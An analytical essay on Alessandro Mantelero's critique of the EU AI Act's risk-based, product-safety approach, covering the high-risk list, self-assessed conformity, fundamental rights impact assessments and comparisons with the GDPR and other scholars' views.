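# Alessandro Mantelero's critique of the EU AI Act's risk-based approach

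## The AI Act's risk rules and Mantelero's writings on them

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, attaches duties to AI systems according to the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has written about the law at each stage from the first proposal to the adopted text. He accepts risk assessment as a way to regulate technology but argues that the Act borrows the wrong version of it, from product safety law. Under product safety law, the question is whether a toy or a lift is safe enough to sell, which Mantelero argues fits badly when privacy or equal treatment is at stake.

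### Four tiers and two routes to high risk

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, which the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes with examples. It bans the first tier, which includes certain kinds of social scoring and software that detects employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems may be sold once they meet requirements such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The third tier carries only transparency duties, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot and can recognise a deepfake. The Act imposes no obligations on the fourth tier, minimal or no risk, which an estimate from the time of the proposal put at 85% of AI systems. General-purpose models, the large models on which many products are built, have separate rules.

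Most of the argument concerns the high-risk tier, which a system can enter in two ways. The first is through existing EU product safety laws, listed in Annex I of the Act, which cover goods such as toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to check the product before sale.

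An AI system can also be high-risk because of what people use it for, even if no earlier safety law covers it. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic processes. In most of these areas, the typical harm is an unfair refusal or a wrong suspicion rather than physical injury.

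### Which text addresses which version

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. Negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, led to the final text of 13 June 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then amended the Act, chiefly to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems.

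Mantelero's background is in data protection and human rights. He has advised the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more member states, and analysed for it the binding treaties that already bear on AI. His 2022 book *Beyond Data* extends that analysis and presents HRESIA, his model for assessing AI, which combines a human rights assessment with an ethical and social one. The book's fourth chapter examines the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which placed almost every duty on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The proposal gave the organisation that uses the system, now called the deployer, no part in managing risk.

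The two later texts were published in the reverse order of the versions of the Act they mainly discuss. *The AI Act* (Mantelero, 2025), a chapter subtitled "A realpolitik compromise and the need to look forward", works from Parliament's 2023 amendments. Mantelero finished it in August 2023 and added an epilogue on the adopted Act when he corrected the proofs. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) deals with the Act as adopted.

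The body of the 2025 chapter criticises some proposals that were dropped during the negotiations, as Mantelero notes in the epilogue. One was a procedure under which a provider would notify the national authority that its system did not belong in the high-risk tier. Another was a list of general principles for all AI that Parliament wanted to add. His broader objections, to how the Act defines and assesses risk, still apply to the final text.

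### One grading tool, three assessments

Suppose a company develops a program that marks students' essays, and a public university wants to buy it. Annex III of the Act lists the evaluation of learning outcomes among its education uses. Mantelero distinguishes three assessments in the Act that are relevant to such a program, each made by a different party.

The legislator decides whether a use belongs on the Act's high-risk list by judging it in general terms, before any particular company is considered. Article 7 sets out the considerations: what the systems are for, how widely they are used, what harm they have done or might do, whether that harm is reversible, how dependent or vulnerable the affected people are, and what redress the law already gives them. Parliament and the Council settled the original list. The Commission reviews it every year and can amend it by delegated act, but Parliament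 and the Council have three months to object before a change takes effect.

Mantelero compares this step to technology assessment, which studies a new technology's likely effects on society based on its known or potential applications. Because nobody examines particular products at this step, a listed use can include harmless cases. Mantelero's example is the 2021 wording on student assessment, which could cover exam software that automates part of the procedure and poses no high risk. Article 6(3) of the adopted Act partly addresses this problem. A provider may treat its system as outside the high-risk tier if, for instance, the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessor. The provider must document that judgment and register the system, and a system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Software that checks whether essays exceed the word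 limit might qualify, but software that awards the marks probably would not.

The provider carries out the second assessment. Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The company must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and take measures against them. For example, it might find that its program gives lower marks to students who write in a second language. It could then retrain the model, or warn universities in the instructions for use. Any risk that remains must be one the company judges "acceptable", a notion from product safety law.

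The conformity assessment under Article 43 takes place before sale and checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For an essay marker, the company does the assessment itself. Parliament and the Council confirm in the Omnibus that, within Annex III, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems. The company can also rely on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following them creates a legal presumption that the company complies.

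Nobody considers this university and its students until the third assessment. Article 27 requires certain deployers, mainly public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. The university would have to ask what happens to a student whom the program marks down, and whether a lecturer also reads the essay. Mantelero defends this division of labour by arguing that each party should manage the risks within its power. A provider cannot foresee every vulnerability of the people its customers will use the product on.

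The steps in this sequence are poorly connected, though. A university can hardly judge the program without knowing what the company found. Article 27 lets a deployer rely, in similar cases, on an assessment the provider has already made, but Mantelero finds only vague provisions that might imply a duty on the provider to share its findings on rights.

Mantelero also objects that the steps lack a common measure. He points out that in Parliament's text, the assessment behind the list used the severity and probability of harm, while the provider's criteria were left to future standards and the deployer had neither criteria nor standards. The company and the university could therefore assess the same program by different methods and disagree. In his epilogue, he concludes that the adopted Act does not solve the problem. He is right about method but a little hard on the text, since Article 3 defines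 risk for the whole Act as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The Act does not specify how a company or a university should measure either one when the harm is to a right.

### The new dates

The company and the university still have time to comply. The duties for Annex III systems were to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponing them entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that are to enforce the rules.

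The Omnibus does not mention Article 27 when it sets these dates, so the start date of the FRIA has to be inferred. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the FRIA falls under Section 3 and applies only to systems that are high-risk through Annex III. The duty therefore begins on 2 December 2027, the same day as the provider's duties for those systems.

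If the essay marker reaches the market before that day, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. According to Parliament and the Council, this grace period covers the type and model, so a copy sold in 2029 is also exempt as long as the design has stayed the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

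The Omnibus kept the order of the three assessments and made only small changes to the wording of Article 27. Deployers may now cross-refer to a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU data protection law already requires for risky uses of personal data, and the Commission's AI Office must allow for this in the questionnaire template it is to provide. Because of the delay, no deployer has yet had to complete a FRIA under Article 27, and no provider of an Annex III system has had to pass the Act's conformity assessment. Mantelero and his opponents therefore have to argue from the text of the law and from experience with older kinds of assessment.

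### Three ways to regulate AI

The EU could have designed the law differently. In the 2022 book, Mantelero compares three approaches, all of which give human rights some role and combine binding rules with softer instruments such as guidelines.

One approach is to regulate by principles. Lawmakers would go field by field through the treaties that states have already accepted, extract their principles and work out what each means for AI. Mantelero tries this on data protection and health care, and arrives at principles such as the primacy of the human being, human control and transparency. For example, the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on biomedicine, contains a principle of beneficence. Mantelero suggests this means that consent cannot be the sole basis for an intervention where a medical AI system is too complex or opaque for patients to give meaningful consent. He thinks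 the approach suits international agreements best, because national laws differ so much and need a common framework.

The Council of Europe's drafts of the time instead proposed a risk assessment centred on rights. Whoever develops or uses an AI system would examine its possible effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and rate them by likelihood and severity. The drafts did not limit this duty to a list of uses. Mantelero is closest to this approach, though he thinks it may be too ambitious. Democracy covers so much that he sees no workable way to measure a technology's effect on it as a whole. It is possible to assess the effect on a particular democratic right, such as access to pluralist information, but Mantelero observes that this is a human rights impact assessment (HRIA), the method that companies already use for projects such as mines.

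The Commission's 2021 proposal represents the remaining approach, which manages risk through product safety and conformity. The law defines in advance which uses are high-risk, and providers follow standard procedures before selling their systems. Mantelero reads the proposal as industrial policy. EU regulations normally harmonise national laws, but in 2021 there were no national AI laws to harmonise, and the proposal's aims included investment and a single market for AI.

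The 2025 chapter adds a political explanation, hence the "realpolitik" in its subtitle. Mantelero argues that legislators tend to tolerate the side effects of a young industry in return for later benefits. Early steam engines often exploded, for example, but the law imposed strict liability only after safety measures had become cheaper. He adds that the EU had a further reason to be lenient, because its own AI companies were weak and regulation was its main means of influence over an industry that foreign firms dominated. The explanation is plausible, but he supports it with historical parallels and offers no evidence from the negotiations.

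Neither institution chose to regulate mainly by principles, but Mantelero expects AI law to grow broader, as data protection law did. Data protection law began in the 1970s with safeguards against the worst risks and broadened over several generations.

The adopted Act also combines rights-centred and conformity-based regulation more than the proposal Mantelero classified in 2022. Parliament added the FRIA, an element of the rights-centred approach, to a law based on conformity, and providers' risk management must also cover fundamental rights. Mantelero welcomes the FRIA but still describes the Act as primarily product safety regulation, which he says is why it pays limited attention to fundamental rights.

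## Product-safety rules and the protection of fundamental rights

Mantelero mainly objects that the Act treats safety and fundamental rights as one kind of problem. In the 2022 book he contrasts two toys. A child's car that partly drives itself could crash, but it has little or no effect on human rights. A doll that talks to children over an internet connection is unlikely to injure anyone, but it may record private conversations. An engineer can test the car's brakes, but no such test can determine what a company should be allowed to learn about a child. Mantelero thinks one law could cover both toys if each kind of risk had its own assessment and remedies. Article 9 of the Act instead applies a single procedure to both kinds of risk.

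### What counts as acceptable

Article 9 requires the risk left after a provider's measures to be "acceptable", but the Act does not define the word. Mantelero traces it to the EU's product safety directive, which at the time counted a product as safe if it posed no risk or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". For example, the law tolerates lift failures once manufacturers have made them very rare.

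Fundamental rights law applies a different test. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a limit on a right only if the law provides for it, the core of the right survives, and the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Suppose the essay-marking program still gives slightly lower marks to students who write in a second language, even after the company has retrained it. A company thinking about acceptable risk would ask whether the remaining gap is small enough. Even if the error rate were low, a court would still ask what justifies the gap and whether the university could have achieved its aim in another way, such as by having lecturers mark the essays.

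Mantelero's interpretation of "acceptable" risk has changed. In 2022 he took the word in its product safety sense, where it means minimal, and reasoned that a high risk to fundamental rights can never be acceptable. In the chapter he finished in 2023, he instead treated the word as permission for companies to sell applications whose risk remains high.

The 2024 article combines the two views. Mantelero accepts that, as a general criterion, acceptability allows a high risk to remain if the benefits justify it, as is normal in industries such as chemicals, where the work is inherently hazardous. But the Act has to be consistent with the Charter and makes no specific exception for fundamental rights, so he concludes that a high risk to a right is not acceptable under the Act either. His one qualification is that where rights or legally protected interests compete, the traditional balancing test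 may still justify a necessary and proportionate restriction. A company must first assess how badly its system affects a right, and only then ask whether a competing right or interest outweighs that effect.

The 2024 reading is the most convincing of the three, because EU legislation ranks below the Charter. It also makes the objection more modest. If Mantelero is right, the Act does not permit high risks to rights, but it uses a word that could lead companies to apply the wrong test. This is still a serious flaw when companies test their own products.

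Mantelero also applies a rule from human rights impact assessment that a company may mitigate a harm to rights only by making it less likely. He argues that making it less severe would mean accepting that some of the harm will happen. This distinction is hard to maintain for software that thousands of people use, since a less likely harm will still happen to some of them. Elsewhere in the same article, he concedes that residual risks sometimes cannot be excluded, and suggests preparing remedies such as compensation.

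Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, raises a more radical objection in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He doubts that risk regulation can protect fundamental rights at all. He argues that conduct either violates a right or does not, so it makes little sense to rank violations from trivial to serious. Risk analysis also tends to assess harm across society as a whole, which can obscure grave harm to a few people.

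If this is correct, it counts against Mantelero too, since he wants assessors to rate the effect on each right from low to very high. His best defence is that courts already consider how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate, even though their verdict is yes or no. He accordingly wants assessors to judge seriousness using the case law on each right.

### The comparison with the GDPR

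Mantelero supports his objection by comparing the Act with the GDPR. In the 2025 chapter, he writes that the GDPR keeps processing with a high risk to individual rights "off the market", and cites Articles 35 and 36. That overstates what the articles require, because a high risk leads to a consultation and the processing is banned only if it is found to be illegal. Article 35 requires an organisation to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate as part of its data protection impact assessment. If a high risk would remain despite the organisation's safeguards, Article 36, as data protection authorities interpret it, requires the organisation to consult them before the processing starts. If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, it must give written advice within eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, and may also use its other powers, including a ban.

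Mantelero described this procedure correctly in the 2022 book. In 2024 he is again more careful, calling high risk an "insurmountable limit" under the GDPR only where no prevailing interest justifies the potential harm.

The AI Act still has no equivalent to this consultation for most Annex III systems. Gauci (2025), in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, a post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog, describes the consultation as a meaningful pause, in which an outside authority is involved before a risky plan goes ahead. Under the AI Act, the company that sells the essay marker decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The university must notify the market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale, of the results of its FRIA, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

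The Act is stricter than the GDPR in one respect, its duty to notify. Mantelero notes that, outside the consultation procedure, data protection authorities examine a DPIA only on their own initiative or when a legal dispute arises, so the new duty may make deployers take the assessment more seriously. The two laws also apply together, so if the university's DPIA shows a high remaining risk to students, Article 36 of the GDPR still requires the university to consult the data protection authority, whatever the company has decided under the AI Act.

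In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) argue that the AI Act retreats from the GDPR's rights-based approach and that this undermines the Act's ability to protect human rights. Both have worked on AI policy at Access Now, a digital rights organisation. Mantelero shares much of their criticism but does not blame risk regulation as such. He considers the GDPR a risk-based law too, but one centred on rights.

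In *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) reject the benchmark altogether. They argue that rights in both laws work in practice as tools for managing risk and balancing interests. Article 36 gives their argument some support because it responds to a high risk with a procedure rather than a prohibition.

Vargas and De Gregorio, by contrast, argue that EU risk regulation for digital technology has moved away from scientific evidence and is increasingly based on constitutional values such as fundamental rights and democracy. These accounts can be reconciled, because fundamental rights have less force in the AI Act than in the GDPR, but far more than in the laws on toys and lifts from which the Act takes its method.

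### The missing principles

The GDPR also contains general principles, and the AI Act has no comparable set. Under the GDPR, however low the risk, an organisation must collect data for a specified purpose, take no more than it needs and delete it when the purpose is served. Mantelero complains that the AI Act only requires companies to reduce the risks of systems they have already decided to build, and gives them no principles for deciding what to build.

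In 2022, Mantelero called it a regulatory paradox that European institutions had put general legal principles into non-binding ethical guidelines but included no framework of such principles in their binding proposals.

Parliament tried to fill the gap in June 2023 with a new Article 4a, which listed six principles for all AI systems. It took them from guidelines by an expert group that the Commission had appointed. One might expect Mantelero to have welcomed the list, but Mantelero found most of it redundant or vague:

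| Principle in Article 4a | Mantelero's assessment |
|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | Refers to data protection rules that already apply |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Mostly repeats existing law; only the call to include diverse actors gives new guidance |
| Human agency and oversight | Partly vague and partly existing law, though the demand for designs that allow human control is useful |
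| Social and environmental well-being | Too ambitious, because many legitimate uses of AI do not benefit everyone and some leave individuals worse off |
| Transparency | Useful, but companies could meet it in many different ways |
| Technical robustness and safety | Well adapted to AI |

Mantelero would have preferred principles on public participation in the design of AI, respect for the values of the communities it affects, and public debate about whether to use AI at all. Such a debate would matter to a university that uses AI to mark essays, because Article 9 requires the company that makes the system to reduce its risks but does not require anyone to consider whether a machine should mark essays.

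The negotiators dropped Article 4a. The adopted Act mentions the expert group's principles only in its preamble, which has no binding force, so the paradox of 2022 remains in the final text. In his epilogue, Mantelero writes that the removal changed little, given the list's defects, and that it confirms the central role of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Without principles for what AI should be like, the protection of rights depends on how well people assess individual systems.

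The complaint about missing principles applies less to high-risk systems, because the Act's detailed rules on data quality, transparency and human oversight cover much of what principles would. It applies most to the large majority of AI systems, which fall below that tier. Mantelero also admits that it may be too early for a set of principles tailored to AI, so their absence seems to reflect the law's early timing more than a drafting error.

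### A first-generation law

Mantelero explains the Act as a first-generation law, lenient towards a young industry. He borrows an image from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in which an evil being offers society a great convenience in exchange for human lives. Societies usually accept such offers, as they did with the car. Light rules also attract companies and investment, which helps the technology mature.

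Mantelero's most recent precedent is the internet. American and European legislators at first limited the liability of internet service providers, even though websites carried illegal and defamatory content. The EU imposed stricter duties on a few platforms, through the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, only after they had become dominant and had the resources to manage content.

Mantelero uses the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg's list of ways a government can shape a technology to show why the EU depends on regulation for its influence over AI. The EU cannot simply use its authority to persuade the industry, it has limited money for AI research, and its fragmented national strategies weaken its bargaining position when public bodies buy AI.

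Mantelero's claim that the EU was lenient with its own weak industry lacked evidence from the negotiations, but Ebers supplies some. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. According to Ebers, this threshold was mainly political, because France and Germany lobbied successfully to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it. The threshold belongs to a different part of the Act from the high-risk rules, but it is the kind of bargain one would expect if Mantelero is right.

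The historical pattern is weaker as a forecast. Mantelero expects later generations of AI law to be stricter, but the first major amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. That amendment is only weak evidence against his forecast, because the pattern took decades to develop in data protection.

Mantelero's historical account is also in tension with his view of rights. The law could tolerate injuries from exploding boilers for a time and partly repair them with money. If fundamental rights allow no such tolerance, a legislator cannot trade them for a stronger AI industry. Yet Mantelero says that some tolerance may be an appropriate strategy in the early stages of a technology. The two positions are compatible if the law is lenient only about the checks it requires in advance. He holds that the rights themselves stay in force, so people can sue a provider or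 deployer for violating them even where the Act required no FRIA.

### Who may weigh the benefits

Ebers thinks the Act is too strict in places where Mantelero thinks it is too lenient. Ebers considers risk-based regulation the right approach to AI, but argues that the Act fails to follow it, partly because it contains no proper risk-benefit analysis. A regulator who counts only the harms will miss the benefits lost when a useful system goes unused. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported his paper, though Ebers states that the research is independent.

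Ebers's main example is medical diagnosis. Some neural networks diagnose more accurately than simpler programs, but nobody can fully explain their results. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer treat this opacity as an acceptable risk if the benefits to patients outweigh it. The AI Act also applies to these devices, and Ebers finds it unclear whether the Act allows the same trade-off.

Mantelero objects to companies doing this kind of weighing. He raises the objection against a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which encourages developers to maximise the benefits of AI as well as reduce its harms. He argues that a company can assess harms because the law already sets the standard, through human rights and mandatory safety rules. No such standard exists for benefits, which might be purely economic. A company that weighs the two would be deciding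 what is good for society, and restricting people's rights on that basis, without any democratic authority. Public bodies differ because the law gives them a mandate and subjects them to democratic scrutiny.

Proving that a system works does not protect fundamental rights either. Mantelero gives the example of tracking drivers in real time to make traffic management cheaper. Careful research might confirm the savings, but the drivers would lose just as much privacy, and lower costs do not make the tracking proportionate.

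In his 2024 article, Mantelero reads "acceptable" as allowing benefits to justify a high risk outside the field of rights, whereas Ebers finds no such weighing in the Act. The Act's wording supports Ebers's reading. Parliament's draft of Article 9 required providers to weigh risk measures against a system's potential benefits, which Mantelero criticised, and the adopted version omits this requirement. Article 7 does require the Commission to consider benefits before it adds a use to the high-risk list, and Ebers wants the Commission to treat them as a separate criterion, weighed against the risks.

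Specifying who weighs the benefits against the risks resolves much of the dispute. Mantelero's argument about legitimacy is weak when applied to a public institution that considers benefits in deciding which uses to regulate, but much stronger when applied to a bank that assesses its own credit-scoring program. The patient who bears the risk of a medical device usually also stands to gain from the diagnosis, whereas in credit scoring the bank gains from faster decisions and the applicant it wrongly refuses bears the loss.

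### The Act as administration

Gauci, a lawyer in Malta who builds on Mei and Sag, suggests that critics are holding the Act to the wrong standard. He argues that the Act is an administrative system written in the language of rights. It coordinates regulators in 27 countries, and its most important duties are ones an inspector can audit, such as technical files, quality systems and compliance with standards. He compares the Act to anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks document and monitor their own risks. Environmental law, by contrast, requires developers to assess a project, with public participation, before the authorities consent to it.

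Gauci's description of the Act is close to Mantelero's view that it is primarily product safety regulation, but the two draw different conclusions from it. Gauci advises companies to build an "evidence machine" and to treat the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as a record of decisions within their risk management. Mantelero insists that the FRIA must be able to change the design and use of a system, because the Charter protects the rights at stake regardless of the Act's administrative character.

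Gauci also slightly overstates the point when he says that the Act is not enforced by an authority that can forbid deployment. Under Article 82, a market surveillance authority that finds a risk to fundamental rights can order corrective measures even against a system that meets all the Act's requirements. But the authority can act only after someone notices the problem, and a student with an unfairly low mark may never learn that the program caused it.

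## The fixed high-risk list and self-assessed conformity

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, determines whether most providers have to look for harm to rights. A company whose program marks essays must manage the risks and assess its own conformity, but a company whose program only suggests essay topics probably has neither duty, even if the program treats some students badly. Mantelero objects to the list being closed and to letting providers check themselves against standards from bodies he considers unfit to judge rights.

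### A closed list and an open one

Mantelero contrasts Annex III with Article 35 of the GDPR, which makes each organisation judge whether its planned use of personal data is likely to create a high risk. Article 35(3) names three cases that always require a data protection impact assessment: automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. These are examples, so an organisation whose plan matches none of them must still consider the risk. Under the AI Act, a provider whose system is neither listed in Annex III nor part of a regulated product has no high-risk duties, even if it knows the system is dangerous.

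In 2022 he proposed that AI regulation follow the GDPR's structure. Developers would have a general duty to assess effects on human rights, and Annex III would become an open list of cases that the law presumes to be high-risk. Legislators would no longer have to hurry to update the list, because the general duty would already cover new applications.

Mantelero cites large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as evidence that a closed list falls behind. Parliament added duties for the providers of such models only in June 2023, two years after the Commission's proposal. The example supports him less than it seems to, because Annex III lists uses and so covers a chatbot that marks essays just as it covers older software. A university that repurposed a general chatbot to mark essays could even take on the provider's duties under Article 25. But the list could not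 deal with a model that has no particular use, however many uses were added. A general duty would have covered these models from the start, although their makers would have had to assess an almost unlimited range of uses.

The list works less well for new uses. Article 7 allows the Commission to add a use only within the eight existing areas, and only if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. A dangerous use outside those areas can be added only through new legislation.

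### Harmless uses inside, risky ones outside

The list also covers systems that do little harm, such as the exam software in Mantelero's example. Ebers also cites tools that find duplicates in a dataset or improve the wording of a text, which can fall under Annex III merely because of the sector where they are used. Their providers can claim an exemption, but they then bear the burden of proof and have to do the paperwork.

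Like Mantelero, Ebers blames the closed categories, which classify typical cases in advance and leave the individual case unexamined. Both conclude that under Article 9 providers mostly reduce risk and do little to estimate it, because the law already classifies the risk as high.

Below the high-risk threshold, the Act imposes at most transparency duties. Ebers gives the example of health software that does not count as a medical device, which can fall outside the high-risk rules even though it may affect the physical or mental health of patients who rely on it. Ebers also criticizes the Act for excluding military AI and largely excluding self-driving vehicles. This objection is weaker, since national security is a matter for the member states and vehicles have their own safety laws.

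A fixed list also gives companies a reason to argue that their systems fall outside it. Mantelero warned in 2022 that operators could avoid the law by denying that their system belonged to a listed category. A general duty would not remove this incentive, because an organisation can also conclude under the GDPR that its plans are unlikely to create a high risk, and skip the DPIA. But it has to consider the people affected to reach that conclusion, whereas a provider can avoid Annex III by arguing only about the meaning of a phrase such as "evaluate learning outcomes".

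### The Commission's power over the list

Mantelero questions the democratic legitimacy of letting the Commission change the list, because changes to it affect whom the law binds. Ebers shares the concern, but he thinks the original list lacked evidence and still wants the Commission to use this power to repair it, adding and removing uses based on evidence.

According to Ebers, the Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and relied heavily on public consultations with closed questions and ready-made answers. Parliament and the Council then proposed further high-risk areas with little or no justification. No official document explains how the criteria now in Article 7 led to the eight areas. Ebers calls the outcome a largely arbitrary political compromise. Mantelero had also criticised the Commission in 2022 for not disclosing its method.

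Mantelero's concern about the Commission's power to change the list is the weakest of his objections to it. If the list is arbitrary, someone needs to be able to correct it quickly, and the ordinary legislative procedure took more than three years to produce this Act. Parliament and the Council can also block a change the Commission proposes. The concern would matter much less under Mantelero's own design, where the list would no longer determine who has to carry out an assessment.

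### Certainty, cost and scenarios

A fixed list has advantages too. A start-up can know before it writes any code whether it will face the Act's main costs. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) say that risk-based laws set clear priorities, which makes it easier to hold policymakers to account. They add that these laws make compliance costs rise with the risk, rather like a tax on harm.

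A general duty would give up some of this. The maker of a spam filter would have to consider its effect on rights, although Mantelero expects the cost to be minimal or negligible where the risk is low. That is plausible for spam filters but less so for borderline systems, whose makers might have to pay an expert to learn that the risk is low.

Comparing the AI Act with the GDPR, Mantelero explains that the GDPR could leave the method of assessment open because it built on more than four decades of data protection law and practice. There was no comparable experience with AI, so a general duty of assessment would have required every developer to apply a method that hardly existed. This is a stronger reason to introduce the duty gradually, or to publish a method first, than to keep the list closed.

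Novelli and colleagues agree with Mantelero that the Act misjudges risk by looking at broad fields of application. Their remedy is to assess realistic scenarios, using a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The framework breaks risk down into four elements, which the essay marker can illustrate:

- The hazard is the source of harm, such as a program trained mostly on essays by native speakers.
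- Exposure covers what the hazard could damage, here equal treatment and access to education.
- Vulnerability is whatever makes some people easier to harm, such as writing in a second language.
- The response consists of existing safeguards, such as a lecturer who rereads every failed essay.

The elements also affect one another. A biased program does more damage when nobody reviews its marks, and a student can lose a scholarship and then a place on a course because of one wrong mark. The authors add a proportionality test from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which compares what a safeguard protects with the harm it does to other values. They intend the test to show whether a risk tier suits the scenario or imposes a grossly disproportionate burden.

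An earlier version of the paper, *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, went further and proposed applying all four tiers to each system. The same essay marker might then be high-risk when its marks determine who graduates and minimal-risk when students use it for practice. This approach describes the danger much better than Annex III does, but is hard to turn into a rule for selling products, because a provider that sells one program to many universities cannot know every scenario in advance, and its duties would vary by customer.

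The 2024 version is more modest. It offers the method to the Commission for implementing the Act, to companies for internal risk management, and to deployers who want to dispute a high-risk label. This last use would give companies another way to argue that the rules don't apply to them. It also relied on a draft of the Act in which the exemption depended on whether the overall risk was significant, whereas the adopted Act sets specific conditions.

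### From notification to exemption

In June 2023, Parliament proposed a procedure for harmless uses of listed systems. A provider who believed that its listed system posed no significant risk would have sent the national authority a "reasoned notification", and the authority would have had three months to reply if it disagreed. Mantelero expected this process to be cumbersome without preventing later lawsuits over classification.

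The negotiators replaced the notification with an exemption in Article 6(3), which providers apply themselves. A system is exempt if it meets any one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, it does preparatory work, it improves the result of something a person has already done, or it detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgment. Software that polishes a lecturer's written feedback meets the third condition, and software that checks whether a lecturer's marks depart from her usual pattern meets the fourth.

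Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider registers the exempted system but shows its documented reasoning to an authority only on request. An authority that suspects a mistake can investigate under Article 80, and a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules faces a fine. Mantelero notes the change in his epilogue but does not say which version he prefers. The notification he criticised better meets his own standard of independent evaluation, because an authority would have received every provider's reasoning without asking for it.

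### How providers classify and assess their own systems

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has collected evidence on how providers might use this freedom. For FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers interviewed providers, deployers and experts from summer 2024 to early 2025. According to FRA's press release, the interviews took place in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden and covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Agence Europe's news item *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* gives the number of interviews as 38. The researchers also held a few focus groups and interviews with people whose rights such systems can affect.

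When the researchers thought a system could be high-risk, interviewees often disagreed or were unsure. People discussing the same system sometimes classified it differently. The Dutch website Privacy-Web reports that some interviewees relied on irrelevant criteria, such as their system using no personal data or only "simple" techniques.

FRA also warns that preparatory work can decide a case. It gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish their country of origin. A provider might call this a preparatory task, but if the software is wrong and no official corrects it, the applicant may lose the protection of asylum. The public would struggle to find out how often this happens, because the Act limits the transparency of registrations in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

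FRA's findings on assessment raise more doubt about the Act's reliance on providers. None of the providers or deployers that FRA interviewed about potentially high-risk systems assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Providers of tools that assess children's reading often failed to consider the right to education. Many relied on human oversight as a safeguard, although the person overseeing the system may trust it too much or miss its mistakes.

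The study cannot show how often providers will misclassify their systems, because the sample is small and the interviews took place before the high-risk duties applied, while many interviewees were still waiting for guidance. It does show that honest confusion can cause errors even without the evasion that Mantelero feared. It also raises a difficulty for his general duty, which would have required many more organisations to make an assessment that even those in high-risk fields were not making. Several interviewees nevertheless expected the Act to help them build better systems and to put competitors on an equal footing.

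Article 6 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on classification, but it had not done so when FRA published its report in December 2025. FRA wants the Commission to interpret the exemption narrowly in these guidelines. If providers apply the exemption too broadly or inconsistently, FRA wants the Commission to consider deleting some of its four conditions. Article 6(7) allows this where reliable evidence shows that it is necessary to maintain the level of protection.

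### Self-assessment by experts

Once a provider accepts that its system is high-risk, it usually carries out its own conformity assessment. The essay marker's provider, for example, examines its own quality management system, compares its technical file with the Act's requirements and confirms that the design matches the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys.

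Mantelero objects to self-assessment without expertise, not to self-assessment itself, which the GDPR also relies on. In his view, the assessment must rest on an independent expert evaluation, because only someone who knows the law on each right can tell how a particular system might affect that right. He also wants the people affected to take part, and he wants a short method to replace the long questionnaire.

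Mantelero cites the self-assessment list that the Commission's expert group on AI produced in 2020 as an example of what to avoid. One of its many questions is whether the system could harm society or democracy, and a company can answer no and go to the next question.

Mantelero is less clear about how independent the experts would be. He allows them to be internal or external, and says the right arrangement depends on the product and the organisation. An employee assessing a product the employer is about to launch is independent only if the employer cannot overrule an unwelcome finding or punish the employee for it, and the Act contains no such protection. Mantelero recommends that experts record how strong their evidence is and how far they agree with each other, which would at least let an authority see where an assessment was guesswork.

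FRA is stricter about oversight, concluding that self-assessment works only when well-funded independent bodies with expertise in fundamental rights oversee it.

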